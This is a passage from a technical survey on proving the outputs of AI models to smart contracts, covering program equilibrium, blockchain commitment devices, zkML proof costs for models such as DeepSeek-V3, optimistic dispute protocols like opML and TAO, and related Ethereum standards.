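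The seller also has to know what the committed agent will do, which the commitment alone doesn't reveal. If the buyer publishes the agent, the seller can run it, find the highest price it accepts and ask for that price. The contract can enforce a simple limit such as $800 directly, without a model, so proving a model's output is worthwhile only for decisions that nobody can write down as a short rule. The contract also controls only the money inside it, so the buyer could still pay the seller another $50 privately.

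### Program equilibrium

Game theorists studied this kind of commitment before smart contracts existed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets the players submit programs that can read each other's text. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

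Tennenholtz also proved that in any game, any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, even if the player responds as well as possible. In the example it is 1. The programs carry out these strategies if all the texts match, and otherwise punish whoever submitted a different text. Game theorists usually get such results from repeated play, where players can punish each other later, but here a single round is enough.

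The theorem assumes that the submitted programs are the ones that run. Commitments and proofs can establish this, and a contract can compare two 32-byte commitments instead of two long texts. But the comparison needs plain Merkle roots. FlashProve's commitments include fresh random numbers, so two companies' identical models would appear different.

Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one extra space would make both players defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If both players use it with a probability of 5%, the chain of simulations takes 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and all the others copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies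 such programs, which respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike. For language models the method would take a lot of computation, because someone would have to prove every simulated run. Each player would also need the other's weights.

### What blockchains have already shown about commitments

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes the agents can make binding commitments, and that smart contracts are a good place to test such commitments. It is a position paper without experiments on AI agents. Its evidence comes from blockchains, where automated traders already compete for large sums.

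One of its examples is a traffic light that signals two drivers what to do. If both obey, each gets an average payoff of 4.3. When the light signals one driver to stop and the other to proceed with caution, the cautious driver gets 6 but would get 7 by speeding. A deposit of more than 1, which a driver loses by disobeying, removes this temptation. But it doesn't stop a driver from bribing whoever controls the light to favour that driver every time, which would be worth up to 2.7 per round.

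The operators who order transactions on a blockchain have a similar power, because they can see other people's transactions before these take effect and insert their own in front. In an auction with several agents, an operator could read the bids and tip off a late bidder. The usual remedy is for everyone to post a hash of their bid first and reveal the bid later. A bidder can then refuse to reveal, so the reveal step also needs a deadline and a default outcome.

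The paper describes cryptographic proofs and monitoring with penalties as two ways to make sure that agents keep their commitments. In 2023 most deployed systems used penalties. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn that penalties fail when a single breach can bring an enormous gain, and mention a $20 million loss. They put the overhead of proofs for networks the size of GPT-2 at 10 to 20 times the inference time, far below what zkComposer's developers later measured.

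### Making a proof small enough to post

Every computer in the network of Ethereum, the largest smart-contract blockchain, repeats a contract's work, so Ethereum charges a fee for each step, measured in gas. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over 3 billion gas for multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, far more than a whole block of transactions may use.

Checking a proof is much less work, but the proof has to be posted to the blockchain first. Ethereum has charged at least 16 gas for most bytes of posted data since 2019. At that rate, posting FlashProve's 18.78 MB proof would alone use about 300 million gas. Posting a result in *TAO* takes about 226,000 gas, roughly 1,300 times less.

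When a proof is too large for a contract to check, the prover can run the verifier's program on it and make a second, smaller proof that the program accepted it for this commitment, input and output. The contract checks only the second proof. Kaizen uses the same technique to cover a whole training run. The second proof can take a lot of computation, because one CPU thread takes 21 seconds to check a FlashProve proof, and the second prover would have to prove all of that work. An error in either circuit would also let false claims through.

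*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this idea, called recursion, to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, cuts each matrix into segments, proves each segment, and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. It alternates between two elliptic curves because each is suited to checking proofs made with the other. Every proof is 32 to 36 KB and takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to check, whether it covers one segment or a whole matrix product. At 16 gas per byte, posting one would use roughly 0.6 million gas, not counting the gas needed to check it.

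Wang timed eight components of DeepSeek-V3 separately, on 24-row inputs, with one workstation's CPU doing the proving. He didn't prove a complete layer, let alone a reply from the model.

| Component | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | 2,447 s |
| Sigmoid function for the router | 2,874 s |
| Turning tokens into numbers | 4,823 s |
| Normalisation, 1,536 numbers per row | 4,970 s |
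| Normalisation, 7,168 numbers per row | 9,941 s |
| Encoding token positions | 19,275 s |
| Softmax | 39,456 s |
| One matrix product | 204,138 s |

Together they took about 80 hours, of which the matrix product took almost 57. The attention part of each layer contains 11 such products of various sizes. A negotiating agent that had to prove its bids this way would need a deadline months or years away.

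Wang expects GPUs to speed this up by several orders of magnitude. He also says that provers can reuse the proofs about the weights, which took about 95% of the time for the matrix product. But those proofs depend on the random number used to test the product, and the prover must not know that number in advance, as in Freivalds' check. Wang doesn't explain how his system would meet this requirement when a prover reuses a proof.

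### Accepting a result unless someone objects

Optimistic systems normally avoid proofs. In opML, a provider posts a result and a deposit, and the contract accepts the result unless someone challenges it within a set period. If a challenger's own run gives a different result, the contract acts as the referee, as in Verde. The two parties compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on, which can narrow a billion instructions down to one in about 30 rounds. The contract executes that instruction, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

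The method requires the parties to commit to the program's memory with a Merkle tree of 27 levels, so each write changes a chain of 27 hashes. That tree covers only 4 GB, but Conway and colleagues' 7-billion-weight LLaMA takes up 26 GB, so their system loads the model in pieces as it needs them. *TAO* avoids instruction-level records by narrowing the dispute to one large operation, such as a matrix product. In its tests, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds and 2.0 to 2.2 million gas, about nine times the cost of posting the result. The challenger's re-runs took 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computation as the original run.

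opML needs only one honest challenger, but, as in Verde, the challenger must have the weights to re-run the model. A seller can't re-run a buyer's secret agent, so it wouldn't know when to object. The negotiating companies could combine the two methods by having the buyer post its bid without a proof and supply one only if the seller pays a fee to demand it.

Customers also have to wait through a challenge period, typically seven days according to *Fortytwo* (2025). Conway and colleagues argued that proofs of large models could take even longer, and that a 7-billion-weight model would need terabytes of memory or more. FlashProve's results for a far larger model have since made both estimates outdated.

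### What is in use

A survey by Allen and colleagues describes several financial applications. Qiro, a lending platform, uses a toolkit called EZKL to prove credit-risk scores and posts the proofs on a blockchain, so investors can check that the declared model produced them. This comes closest to the pattern in this section, although credit-risk models are usually far smaller than language models, and the survey gives no usage figures. In a NovaNet demonstration, a model decides whether to authorise an agent's payment, but only a hash of the proof goes on the blockchain. A contract can't check the proof from the hash alone before paying, though an auditor can check the proof later.

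*Fortytwo* reports that an opML service from the company ORA has run millions of inferences without a successful attack. This claim is second-hand, and it wouldn't account for false results that went undetected. *TAO* reports its own cost measurements, but they come from an Ethereum test network, where no real money is at stake.

Ethereum has two related systems in operation. The Block reports that the Ethereum Foundation has launched zkAPI, which lets people pay for AI services anonymously. Its proofs show that a request is funded, but not which model answered it. ERC-8004, a standard for identifying AI agents, went live in January 2026. It includes a registry where contracts can look up the results of checks on an agent's work, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025). The registry records these results but does not perform the checks.

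Other standards exist mainly as documents. ERC-7992 sets out how contracts should register models and check proofs of inference. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes the standard and notes that early zkML work proved image classifiers orders of magnitude smaller than the models behind today's agents. In March 2026, the blockchain developer Lithosphere (2026) announced LEP100-5, a standard that ties together hashes of the model, the input and the output. The press release names no model proved under the standard and gives no proving times, costs or users.

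None of these cases involves a contract that pays out on a proof of a large language model's reply. Two companies that wanted the negotiating contract now could have a language model write the messages and a small committed network choose the price from the recorded offers. Only the small network would need a proof, and South and colleagues produced one in less than a second for the smallest network they tested.
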